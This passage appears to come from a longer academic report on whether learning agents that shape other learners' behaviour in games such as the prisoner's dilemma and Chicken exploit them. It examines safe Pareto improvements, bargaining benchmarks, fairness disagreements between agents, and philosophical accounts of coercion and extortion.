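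The difficulty is general. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider an agreement between two drivers in a game of Chicken to toss a coin over who swerves. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither sees any benefit in a coin toss. Each also has a reason to pretend to expect this, since a driver who seems sure to go straight gets better terms.

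### Safe Pareto improvements

One way around the problem is to demand an improvement over every outcome that the default game might have produced. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed this idea for players who hand their decisions over to representatives. Let $\Pi(\Gamma)$ be the outcome that the representatives reach in the original game $\Gamma$, and $\Pi(\Gamma^s)$ the outcome they reach in a replacement game. The replacement is a *safe Pareto improvement* if, with certainty and for every player,

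$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u(\Pi(\Gamma)).$$

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both send an army to demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also send only their leaders to make the demand. But sending an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so the commissions would never choose to go unarmed.

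The countries then agree to change the instructions. Each commission may choose only unarmed options, and it must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it gave each country −3. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so a commission that would have demanded the desert still demands it. The only difference is that two clashing demands now actually give each country 1 instead of −3, so nobody has to estimate how likely the war was.

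The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for agents like those in the Chicken experiments, where giving one player's moves new letters changed the equilibrium.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) widens the definition to any change in the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. This definition can serve as a test of shaping. The Chicken shaper fails because the learner gets 2 less per round whenever it would otherwise have gone straight. The shaper in the modified prisoner's dilemma passes, judging by the baseline runs, which all ended at 1.00. The stag hunt shaper comes very close to passing,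 since its learner gets 3.96, slightly less than the roughly 4 earned by the one naive pair that found the better equilibrium.

The test can be very hard to pass. Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out which games allow a safe improvement when players can commit to joint plans, give up some of their payoff, or pay each other. Under their conditions, none of these commitments allows a safe improvement in the Chicken game above. Every outcome except the crash already gives the two players a total of 4, so any gain for one would have to come from the other.

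An outsider can still help by buying a claim on what is left over. The players first play Chicken on paper, then carry out a real outcome worth 4 in total, with payments that give each of them exactly the paper result. After a crash on paper, each must end up with −5, so 14 units are left over. The players sell the outsider the right to this remainder in advance and split the price. If each goes straight one time in seven, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 14/49 on average, or about 0.29. Any positive price leaves both players better off than in the original game, however they play.

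Such schemes need binding agreements that a naive learner can't make. They also preserve any advantage one player had in the default outcome. A shaper that taught two learners playing Chicken to take turns, for an average of 2 each, would fail the test because one of them might otherwise have had 3. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the learner has no complaint about its payoff, at least compared with the default, but failing is much weaker evidence that it has one.

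### Is it enough that both gain?

Suppose the baseline is settled and both players gain. According to a principle known as *Pareto permissibility*, a transaction is morally permissible if everyone involved consents and gains, and nobody else loses. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out an argument for this conclusion, which has three premises:

1. A may permissibly refuse to deal with B at all.
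2. Dealing with B on terms that B accepts and that benefit both can't be morally worse than refusing.
3. An option that is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible.

If all three premises are true, A may deal with B on any terms that both accept and gain from, however lopsided. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the second premise the *non-worseness claim* and rejected it.

Richard discusses one of Wertheimer's cases in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*. Joe is stranded in a snowstorm, and Jane can tow him out. A fair price would be 50 denarii, but Jane is greedy and wants 100, the most Joe would pay. At a price just under 100, both are better off than with no rescue. But if a second rescuer turned up, competition would bring the price down to 50, and by that standard Joe is paying almost twice what he should.

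The same question arises on a larger scale with sweatshops. A company from a rich country offers long hours, bleak conditions and low pay, and workers accept because their alternatives are worse. Defenders of such jobs point out that hardly anyone blames a company that opens no factory and does nothing for these workers. It therefore seems perverse to blame the company that made them somewhat better off.

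Each premise has its critics. Berkey gives a case where the first one fails. A has a single dose of a drug that cost $10, and B will die without it. A demands 90 per cent of everything B will ever earn, and B agrees. Both gain, but A had no right to let B die, so the argument does not apply. Berkey then imagines ten patients who all beg for the same terms. A picks one, and the other nine die. Berkey argues that the nine have complaints at least as strong as that of the patient who got the drug. Comparing the chosen patient's position before and after the deal would miss the other nine patients' complaints.

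Most philosophers who write on exploitation doubt the second premise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert is better off than with no water, but worse off than with water at a fair price. The non-worseness claim relies only on the first comparison. A weaker claim is that *some* mutually beneficial deal is better than no deal. This preserves the idea that helping is better than doing nothing, but allows a greedy offer to be worse than no offer when a fair one was available.

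One can also reject the third premise. Perhaps Jane may stay at home, but if she goes out to rescue Joe, she has to do so on decent terms. In that case, the fact that she may stay at home wouldn't make the greedy rescue permissible.

ZD extortion can pass the Pareto test while giving the learner almost none of the gain. Even at χ = 100, a fully cooperative learner earns about 1.03 and the extortioner about 4.31, so both do better than in the naive outcome. By the Pareto test alone, this strategy would be acceptable, even though the extortioner could have given the learner 3 by playing tit-for-tat.

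Pareto permissibility doesn't clearly cover this case, because it requires consent and a naive learner has not agreed to anything. But consent wouldn't remove the worry about how the gains are split, which arises even though Joe agrees to Jane's price. On most accounts, exploitation is wrong because it divides the gains unfairly. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, argues that this position can't be sustained.

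Stopping an arrangement may do harm even if it is exploitative. Richard describes the "reasonable view", on which a low wage can wrong workers, but outsiders still should not interfere in ways that would make the employer withdraw the job. Someone who can switch off a χ = 3 extortioner faces a similar choice. Replacing the extortioner with a naive learner lowers the other learner's payoff from 1.91 to 1, while replacing it with a tit-for-tat player raises that payoff to 3.

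### Can shaping be acceptable if the learner loses?

The test may also be too strict. An M-FOS agent can earn 3.88 a round by exploiting a naive learner. If a second M-FOS agent takes the naive learner's place, the two learn to cooperate for 2.99 each, so the first agent loses 0.89 a round because its new partner influenced what it learned. This shaping fails the test if the baseline is what the first agent earned before the encounter, but it would be odd to call the new partner exploitative when it only refused to be exploited. The same problem arises with the Chicken player who always goes straight, when a shaper teaches it to take turns.

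Games of pure competition are a harder case. In matching pennies, one player wins a unit if the two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. In the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper won almost every round. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so any shaper that profits fails the test. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence.

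The encyclopedia's account of harmful exploitation suggests a way to repair this test. On that account, the victim must end up worse off than she was and also worse off than she was entitled to be. The M-FOS agent would then count as harmfully exploited only if it was entitled to its 3.88. But applying the second condition requires a judgment about what the agent was entitled to, which payoff records don't contain.

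A modest standard is that every player is entitled to what it can guarantee itself without anyone's cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 a round by always defecting. The learner that got 0.10 therefore received less than it was entitled to, while the extortioner's learner, with 1.91, did not. In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always swerving, so the shaper that takes 3 every time still leaves the learner all it is entitled to. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee itself an average of 0 by choosing at random, but the learner got −0.99. By this standard, the matching pennies shaper wrongs the learner and the Chicken shaper doesn't, even though matching pennies is an open contest and the Chicken players could have cooperated by both swerving.

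## Fair division of the gains

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players together earn 4 more units a round by both cooperating than by both defecting. The amount each player can guarantee itself doesn't determine how this surplus should be divided. On most philosophical accounts, exploitation is taking too much of such a surplus. This would explain how a deal can benefit both parties and still be morally worse than no deal, contrary to the non-worseness claim.

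The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker whose labour is worth $10 an hour to an employer and who can subsist on $2. If the wage is $3, the employer gets $7 of the $8 surplus and the worker gets $1. An extortioner with χ = 3 leaves the learner a quarter of the surplus, which is more than the eighth this employer leaves the worker. But calling either share too small requires a benchmark for a fair share.

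### Four benchmarks

Let $d_S$ and $d_L$ be the payoffs to the shaper and the learner if they fail to agree. Economists call this pair the *disagreement point*. If an agreement gives them payoffs $v_S$ and $v_L$, their gains are $g_S = v_S - d_S$ and $g_L = v_L - d_L$. We assume that the players can mix outcomes, for instance by alternating between them.

The simplest benchmark is *equal gains*. Among the efficient outcomes, those that can't be improved for one player without a loss for the other, it selects the one where

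$$g_S = g_L.$$

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from conditions that a solution should meet. No available outcome may be better for both players. In a symmetric situation, both should gain equally. If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it should remain the solution. Only one rule meets these conditions whatever units each player's payoffs come in, and it maximises the product of the gains:

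$$\max\; g_S \cdot g_L.$$

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each player a gain of 1. No available pair of gains can now add up to more than 2, since mixing such a pair with (1, 1) would yield a product above 1. All available outcomes therefore lie in a larger symmetric set in which (1, 1) is the best equal outcome. This makes (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and because it is also available in the original set, it is the solution there too.

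Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived another rule from different axioms. Let $g^{\max}$ be the most a player could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient outcome that gives both players the same fraction of their maximum:

$$\frac{g_S}{g_S^{\max}} = \frac{g_L}{g_L^{\max}}.$$

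This rule gives up Nash's condition about disappearing options. In return, a player never loses because the possible agreements have improved in its favour.

Wertheimer's benchmark comes from markets instead. He held that a price is fair if the good would fetch it in a hypothetical competitive market whose traders are well informed and under no undue pressure. If demand and supply in that market are $D(p)$ and $S(p)$, the fair price $p^*$ satisfies

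$$D(p^*) = S(p^*).$$

In such a market, nobody can profit from a particular buyer's desperation or poor judgement. An actual market may fall well short of this.

All four benchmarks select (3, 3) in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the disagreement point. Each player then gains 2, and the product of the gains is 4, compared with about 2.48 for the χ = 3 extortioner and a fully cooperative learner. The most either player could gain is 10/3, for a payoff of about 4.33, which an extortioner approaches as χ grows. At (3, 3), each gets 60 per cent of that maximum gain. If many such players can choose their partners freely, any two who earn less than 3 can leave their partners and earn 3 each together, so competition pushes everyone towards an even split.

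### An asymmetric prisoner's dilemma

The benchmarks give different results once the players' positions differ. The following game lists the shaper's payoff first. Defection is still better for each player whatever the other does, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 8, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Shaper defects** | 12, 0 | 2, 3 |

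Compared with mutual defection, the shaper gains 6 and the learner 3 from mutual cooperation. To give the learner a larger share, the players can agree to let it defect in a fraction $t$ of rounds while the shaper keeps cooperating. The shaper then gains $6 - 8t$ and the learner $3 + 4t$. The shaper could gain at most 8 and the learner at most 6.

| Benchmark | Agreed pattern of play | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
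|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Both always cooperate | 8 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Learner may defect in 3 rounds out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Equal gains | Learner may defect in 1 round out of 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Competition, learners plentiful | Shaper may defect in 1 round out of 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Competition, shapers plentiful | Learner may defect in 3 rounds out of 4 | 2 | 9 |

Of the first three solutions, Nash's is the best for the shaper. This fits *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), which describes Nash's rule as generally more sensitive than Kalai and Smorodinsky's to one player's bargaining advantage.

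The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives a player better terms for having more to gain from exploiting the other, even if the player never does so under the agreement. If the shaper's payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 12 to 10, its maximum gain drops from 8 to 7, and the learner's fair gain rises from 3.6 to about 3.79, even though the shaper never defects under either agreement.

The competitive benchmark doesn't determine a single division of the gains. If every pair needs one shaper and one learner, and an unmatched player gets its mutual-defection payoff, the scarcer side can take the whole surplus. If there are equal numbers of shapers and learners, many divisions are stable.

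A common objection to Wertheimer is based on this dependence on numbers. Ruth Sample pointed out that poor countries with many workers and few employers can have competitive labour markets and very low wages (Kuyumcuoğlu, 2023, *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*). Jeremy Snyder added that such a wage may not cover basic needs. Defenders can reply that the low wage results from misfortune or from some other wrong, such as colonisation or corrupt government, and that the employer isn't exploiting anyone. Wertheimer allowed that a non-exploitative price might still be unjust. His benchmark is also hard to apply to rare goods. A collector who needs one last piece of porcelain may seem overcharged, but the piece wouldn't be a collector's item if many sellers had it.

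Equal division gives a counterintuitive result in a different case. If the hiker who pays $1,000 for water in the desert values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of the surplus. Equal division would set the price at about $500,000 and imply that the hiker is exploiting the seller. A competitive price of a few dollars is far closer to what most people think fair.

Much of this contrast arises because the hiker stands to lose so much that any deal that avoids the loss looks like a great gain. A learner in a bad position faces the same problem. The worse its alternative, the more it gains from almost any agreement, and the fewer grounds it has for complaint if fairness means dividing the gains equally.

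### Payoffs in different units

Equal division also assumes that a unit of the shaper's payoff is comparable to a unit of the learner's. Doubling all the shaper's payoffs in the asymmetric game doesn't change its preferences, but equal division then lets the learner defect in 9 rounds out of 20 instead of 5. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements don't change.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic divide in bargaining theory over whether utilities can be compared between people. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule treat them as not comparable, whereas equalising gains or maximising the sum of payoffs requires comparable utilities. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. We can't conclude that Bill gained more, because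 each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

The problem is acute for artificial learners, whose rewards are numbers that a designer chose. In the modified prisoner's dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues tested, the shaper gained 4.88 over mutual defection and the learner gained 1.86. Mutual cooperation in that game is fair by Nash's rule, even though the shaper's added reward makes the gains look lopsided.

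One reply is to measure each agent's rewards against its own range. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied learners that are penalized when their rewards differ from others'. In an asymmetric dilemma, this penalty can push the agent with lower rewards to defect in order to narrow the gap. Their example is a prisoner who always gets five extra years because of a previous conviction. Under mutual cooperation, this prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's rewards by the highest and lowest values it had experienced, and found that cooperation emerged faster in asymmetric games. Subtracting the disagreement payoff would have been enough in the prisoner example, because the extra years are in both the cooperative payoff and the disagreement payoff and cancel out. Rescaling matters when one agent's rewards also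 vary more than the other's.

Solutions that are unaffected by rescaling payoffs can still look unfair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers a risk-neutral agent dividing a pie with another agent. If the other agent is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives the risk-neutral agent 2/3 of the pie, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it about 0.618. Both rules leave the cautious agent with less than half, and it's hard to see why caution should reduce anyone's fair share. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for another candidate, the *relative utilitarian* solution, which puts both players' payoffs on a common scale and then maximises their sum. In the asymmetric game, this again selects mutual cooperation.

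### Who sets the disagreement point?

DUOS earned 3.96 a round in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and left its naive learner with 0.90. If DUOS then offered to divide any further gains fairly, with these payoffs as the disagreement point, equal gains would give it 4.22 and the learner 1.16. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would both give it 4.18 and the learner 1.23. A shaper can therefore exploit first, bargain fairly afterwards, and keep nearly everything it gained by exploiting.

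Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who switches from cooperation to defection lowers the other's payoff by 3 or 4 units. One remedy is to set the disagreement point at the payoff each player can guarantee itself. In the DUOS case, this returns the benchmarks to (3, 3).

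An unfair advantage can also come from outside the game. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a traveller whose hotel room was burgled must sell a phone at once. With more time it might fetch $1,000, but the traveller would now take $100, and the only buyer would pay up to $200. If both value money linearly, the Nash solution is $150. This divides the gains evenly, but the price is still low because the burglary forced a quick sale.

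*Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (Cassee, 2021) shows that an outside option can change which split is fair even if nothing about the joint work changes. Suppose two agents contribute equally to a project worth 8 units, and each could produce 1 unit alone. Under the equal-gains standard, each gets 4. If one of them receives an outside offer worth 3, the fair split becomes 5 for that agent and 3 for the other. By this standard, terms that were exploitative can become fair simply because the stronger party has found another partner.

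Cassee argues that ignoring outside options altogether is also awkward, because people can often choose between a direct loss and a missed opportunity. The remaining remedy is a hypothetical baseline that equalises the two parties' alternatives. This gives a more plausible answer, but it requires a judgement about which inequalities to correct, and that judgement can't be derived from the payoff table. Bargaining rules that reward patience or the right to make the first offer require the same judgement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that no amount of training removes the first mover's advantage.

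### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Since several benchmarks are defensible, two well-meaning agents may adopt different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents interact. One of its games is an asymmetric version of the concert problem. Going to Bach together gives the players 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 each, and going to different concerts gives them nothing. Bach has the highest total, Stravinsky has equal payoffs, and tossing a coin between them maximises Nash's product. If the players insist on different principles, both get 0.

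Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents separately and then had agents from different pairs play each other. The agents still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the asymmetric concert game they often failed to coordinate when their original pairs had settled on different efficient outcomes.

A second experiment used a version of the Coin Game in which taking shared coins maximises the total but favours one player. A norm that also values equality lets the other player take some coins alone. Each agent cooperated according to its given norm and punished anything it classified as defection. On a scale from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (optimal by at least one of the norms), two agents that both valued equality scored 0.95. When the favoured player maximised the total and the other valued equality, they scored 0.12. With the norms swapped, they scored 0.92,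 probably because players clash only when each claims more than the other allows, and a favoured player that values equality offers more than its partner asks for.

The asymmetric prisoner's dilemma above has the same structure. A learner that follows equal gains defects in a quarter of the rounds and treats those defections as part of the deal, while a shaper that follows Nash's rule treats each one as a betrayal.

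To reduce such clashes, Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept several norms and check whether the other agent is following one of them before punishing it. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the player that maximised the total became flexible, and to 0.69 when the other did. But an agent that accepts either norm ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A shaper that can predict this has a reason to be stubborn, or to adopt a fairness norm because that norm gives it a high score.

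Later work with language models found other problems. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both negotiating agents requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse joint result than was possible. The agents' projects had different needs, but the agents often split the resource equally without discovering this difference. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of fairness, while language models accepted most offers.

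If an agent accepts most offers, others have a reason to make it bad offers, but if it rejects every unfair offer, it loses all the gains from cooperation whenever the other side won't offer more. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for agents that can resist exploitation and still cooperate with others whose notions of fairness differ from their own.

### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

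One way to do this is to accept unfair demands at random, with a probability just low enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose that two agents can share 12 units, that the learner considers 6:6 fair, and that the other agent demands 7:5. If the learner accepts with probability 6/7, the demander expects $7 \times 6/7 = 6$, exactly what a fair offer would have brought. The learner therefore accepts with slightly less than that probability. In general, if the demander's fair share is $F$ and it demands $x > F$, the learner accepts with probability

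$$p(x) = \frac{F}{x} - \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is a small margin. The margin should grow with the demand, so that greedier demands earn less than mildly unfair ones.

| Demand | Acceptance probability, just under | Demander expects, just under | Learner expects, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:5 | 6/7 | 6 | 4.29 |
| 8:4 | 3/4 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 9:3 | 2/3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 11:1 | 6/11 | 6 | 0.55 |

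The learner accepts more than half the time even when the other player demands 11 of the 12 units. It gets more this way than by refusing outright, and the other player still has no reason to demand more than 6.

The same method works against ZD extortion. A fully cooperative learner lets a χ = 3 extortioner gain 2.73 a round over mutual defection, while the fair gain is 2. The learner's own play determines where the two payoffs fall on the extortion line, so it can comply just under 11/15 of the way. The extortioner then averages slightly less than the 3 a round it would get by playing tit-for-tat with a cooperator. The learner averages about 1.67 instead of 1.91, still well above the 1 it would get from permanent defection.

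Like outright refusal, this achieves nothing against a fixed extortioner, and it lowers the learner's payoff by 0.24 a round. The learner also has to know the other player's payoffs well enough to calculate $F/x$, and a naive learner doesn't represent those payoffs at all.

When the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, both lose. If the first agent believes that 7:5 is fair because it did more of the work, and the second believes in 6:6, one offer in seven fails and together they lose an average of about 1.71 of the 12 units. In the asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, if the shaper insists on the Nash solution, with gains of 6 for itself and 3 for the learner, while the learner believes in equal gains of 4 each, the learner accepts just under two-thirds of the time. The expected gains then fall to about 4 and 2. Both would have done better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky compromise of 4.8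 and 3.6.

Overstating its fair share doesn't help a learner whose partner won't change its offer. A learner that claims 8 of the 12 units as its fair share accepts a 6:6 offer with probability just under 4/6, so it gets about 4 units on average instead of the 6 it would get by always accepting. Overstating may help against a partner that is willing to change its offer.

Agents that can read each other's programs have another way to limit the loss. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* considers programs that renegotiate after making incompatible demands. Under its assumptions about what players believe, each player has reason to accept a renegotiation that gives everyone at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the asymmetric concert game, the players would get at least 2 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. More rounds of renegotiation may add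 very little, because each side has an incentive to offer the smallest improvement it can.

### Is the unfair division what makes exploitation wrong?

A split can be fair even when the shaper behaved badly or the players did poorly. A shaper could bring a learner to (3, 3) by deceiving it, and the section on persuasion and manipulation discusses an adversary trained for fair outcomes. Two permanent defectors divide a surplus of zero equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the similar example of two bargainers who could gain 50 each but carelessly waste part of it and gain 40 each, which is inefficient but hardly unfair. A defender of the distributive account can accept all this, because the account is about what makes exploitation wrong, and deception and waste are different faults.

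Ferguson objects to the account more directly. He once planned to sell an old smartwatch, worth about $75, to a neighbour for $20, but ended up giving it away. He argues that if he may sell it for $75 or give it away, he may also accept any price in between, and the buyer does him no wrong. In his view, valid consent cancels the wrong of an unfair division, so exploitation is wrong only when something has made the consent invalid, such as fraud, coercion or pressure that interferes with deliberation. Unfairness is secondary in such cases because the fraud or threat lets the exploiter take so much. The argument doesn't cover naive learners, which consent to nothing, but it would apply to a learner that understood a 7:5 offer and freely accepted it.

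The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Nicholas Vrousalis's view that exploitation is a form of domination, in which the exploiter enriches itself by getting the other party to treat the exploiter's power as a reason to act. On this view, exploitation can occur even when the gains are divided fairly. Richard Arneson replied that taking advantage of someone's vulnerability is often harmless. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, and nobody objects unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis's condition also fits a naive learner poorly, because such a learner doesn't treat the shaper's power as a reason to act. It better fits a learner that understands what an extortioner is doing and gives in because it can't change the terms.

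Other accounts appeal to disrespect. For Jonathan Wolff, exploiting someone means using their circumstances in a way that fails to recognise them as an end in themselves. For Sample, it includes profiting from an injustice or neglecting someone's basic needs. The Encyclopedia argues that both accounts depend on fairness, because the disrespect consists largely in offering unfair terms. The accounts explain why unfair terms insult someone as well as giving them too little, but they don't provide a separate test for exploitation. Applying them to a learning program also raises the question of whether one can disrespect a program.

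In earlier work, Ferguson held that A exploits B if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that these gains wrong B. Without the condition about belief, he argued, almost every transaction would be exploitative, since hardly any divides the surplus exactly fairly, and often neither party can tell who got too much. M-FOS has no beliefs about wronging anyone, so by this definition it doesn't exploit the naive learner that it leaves with 1.08 a round. A person who deploys M-FOS for profit, knowing what it does to learners, might be exploiting them.

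## Coercive threats and how they differ from ZD extortion

If Ferguson is right that free consent cancels the wrong of an unfair split, then whether such a split is wrong depends largely on whether anyone was threatened. A threat can also matter when the split is fair, since a shaper could threaten a learner into (3, 3). A ZD extortioner makes no explicit threat, so whether it threatens the learner depends on what counts as a threat. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969).

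### Threats, offers and baselines

Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. The wording of a proposal doesn't settle which of the two it is. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out. The entry's method is to take the alternative that the recipient likes less and compare it with a baseline $b$. If the recipient gets $u_{\text{comply}}$ by complying and $u_{\text{refuse}}$ by refusing, the proposal is a threat when

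$$\min(u_{\text{comply}},\,u_{\text{refuse}}) < b,$$

and otherwise an offer. The robber's victim normally keeps both money and life, so the robber makes a threat. A travel agent's customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, but nobody normally gets a free holiday, so the agent makes an offer.

Nozick distinguished two baselines for telling a threat from an offer. The *statistical baseline* is what would normally happen, and the *moral baseline* is what morality requires. They usually agree, but they differ in his best-known case, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave is no worse off than usual if he refuses. It is a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should beat the slave at all.

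When the baselines give different results, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. In another of his cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. Morality may require the dealer to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new terms are also a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's article, objects that a shop that raises its bread prices may be making a bad offer but surely isn't threatening anyone.

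Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, uses a morally neutral baseline and concedes that the slave owner makes an offer. He calls it a *coercive offer* because the slave would much prefer to start from freedom and the owner actively prevents him from doing so. Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. A kidnaps a worker from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and then offers him a terrible job. B, who had no part in the kidnapping, offers him an equally terrible job, and so exploits the worker as A does but does not coerce him.

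Zimmerman avoids the moral baseline because coercion is supposed to be wrong for taking away freedom. If a proposal is coercive because it violates some earlier right, that violation explains the wrong without any reference to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be mostly verbal. In the island case, the kidnapping coerces the worker, and the job offer takes advantage of the kidnapping.

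Joel Feinberg judged coercion by how much pressure a proposal puts on the recipient, not by comparing it with a baseline. Suppose a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother, who is poor, sleeps with him. Feinberg held that this offer coerces her, even though the millionaire did nothing to make the child ill. Zimmerman would call it exploitation instead. Feinberg's approach has odd results at the extremes. A sufficiently tempting offer can also exert great pressure, so it could count as coercive, and someone terrified of being patted on the back would be coerced by the threat of a pat.

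Alan Wertheimer kept the moral baseline and added a second requirement. A coercive proposal must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers unless they commit murder meets only the first requirement.

Suppose the χ = 3 extortioner announces its strategy. A learner that refuses gets 1 a round, and one that complies gets 1.91. The announcement is an offer if the baseline is 1, which is what two naive learners each get, and a threat if the baseline is 3, which is what the learner could expect among tit-for-tat players. Under Wertheimer's account, it is a threat only if the learner has a right to better terms. Under Zimmerman's, an extortioner that merely withholds its own cooperation resembles factory owner B, but one that also stops the learner from finding other partners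 resembles A. Feinberg's account requires knowing how hard it is for the learner to live on 1 a round, which a payoff table doesn't show.

Nozick also required the coercer to communicate the threat, and the victim to comply partly to avoid what was threatened. Neither condition holds when an extortioner doesn't announce its strategy to a naive learner, since the learner just follows its payoff gradient. These conditions may be too strict for learning programs. Zimmerman thinks people can coerce animals that merely calculate how to get what they want, and many of the theorists Kiener surveys treat coercion as a technique, which someone can use whether or not it succeeds.

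### Extortion in a small game tree

A more formal approach defines extortion by the order of the payoffs in a small game tree. The would-be extorter either leaves the victim alone, which leads to the *default*, or makes a threat. The victim then *surrenders* or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either *executes* the threat or *relents*. For this to be extortion, the payoffs must meet these conditions:

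1. The extorter likes surrender best of all the outcomes.
2. The victim likes surrender less than the default.
3. The extorter likes execution less than relenting and less than the default.
4. The victim likes execution less than the default.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining. Each side in a trade negotiation can threaten to walk away, but doing so only restores the default.

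Adding a move to the game gives a clear case of extortion. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, but the shaper can also *punish*, in which case it gets 0 and the learner gets −2, whatever the learner does. The shaper defects after each round in which the learner cooperates and punishes after each round in which the learner defects. In the long run, if the learner always cooperates, it gets 0 a round and the shaper gets 5. If the learner always defects, it gets −2 a round and the shaper gets 0.

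The learner does best to comply. A single defection earns it 1 instead of 0, but in the next round it gets −2 instead of 0. A naive learner ends up complying too. If it cooperates with a constant probability $q$, its average payoff is

$$q(1-q) - 2(1-q) = -(1-q)(2-q),$$

and the slope of this expression is $3-2q$, which is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1. The learner climbs to full cooperation and a payoff of 0, which is less than mutual defection would give it.

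The table below shows whether this punisher and the χ = 3 extortioner meet the conditions. For the extortioner, surrender means the learner always cooperates, and execution means the extortioner keeps its strategy while the learner always defects. The extortioner relents by switching to tit-for-tat, after which both cooperate. The punisher relents by returning to mutual defection.

| Condition | Extortioner, default (1, 1) | Extortioner, default (3, 3) | Punisher, default (1, 1) |
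|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender is best for the shaper | 3.73 against 3: yes | 3.73 against 3: yes | 5 against 1: yes |
| Surrender is worse than the default for the learner | 1.91 against 1: no | 1.91 against 3: yes | 0 against 1: yes |
| Execution is worse than relenting for the shaper | 1 against 3: yes | 1 against 3: yes | 0 against 1: yes |
| Execution is worse than the default for the shaper | 1 against 1: no | 1 against 3: yes | 0 against 1: yes |
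| Execution is worse than the default for the learner | 1 against 1: no | 1 against 3: yes | −2 against 1: yes |

If the default is mutual defection, the ZD extortioner is only a hard bargainer, because a learner that refuses still gets the default payoff of 1 per round. If the default is mutual cooperation, the extortioner meets every condition, as the punisher does under either default.

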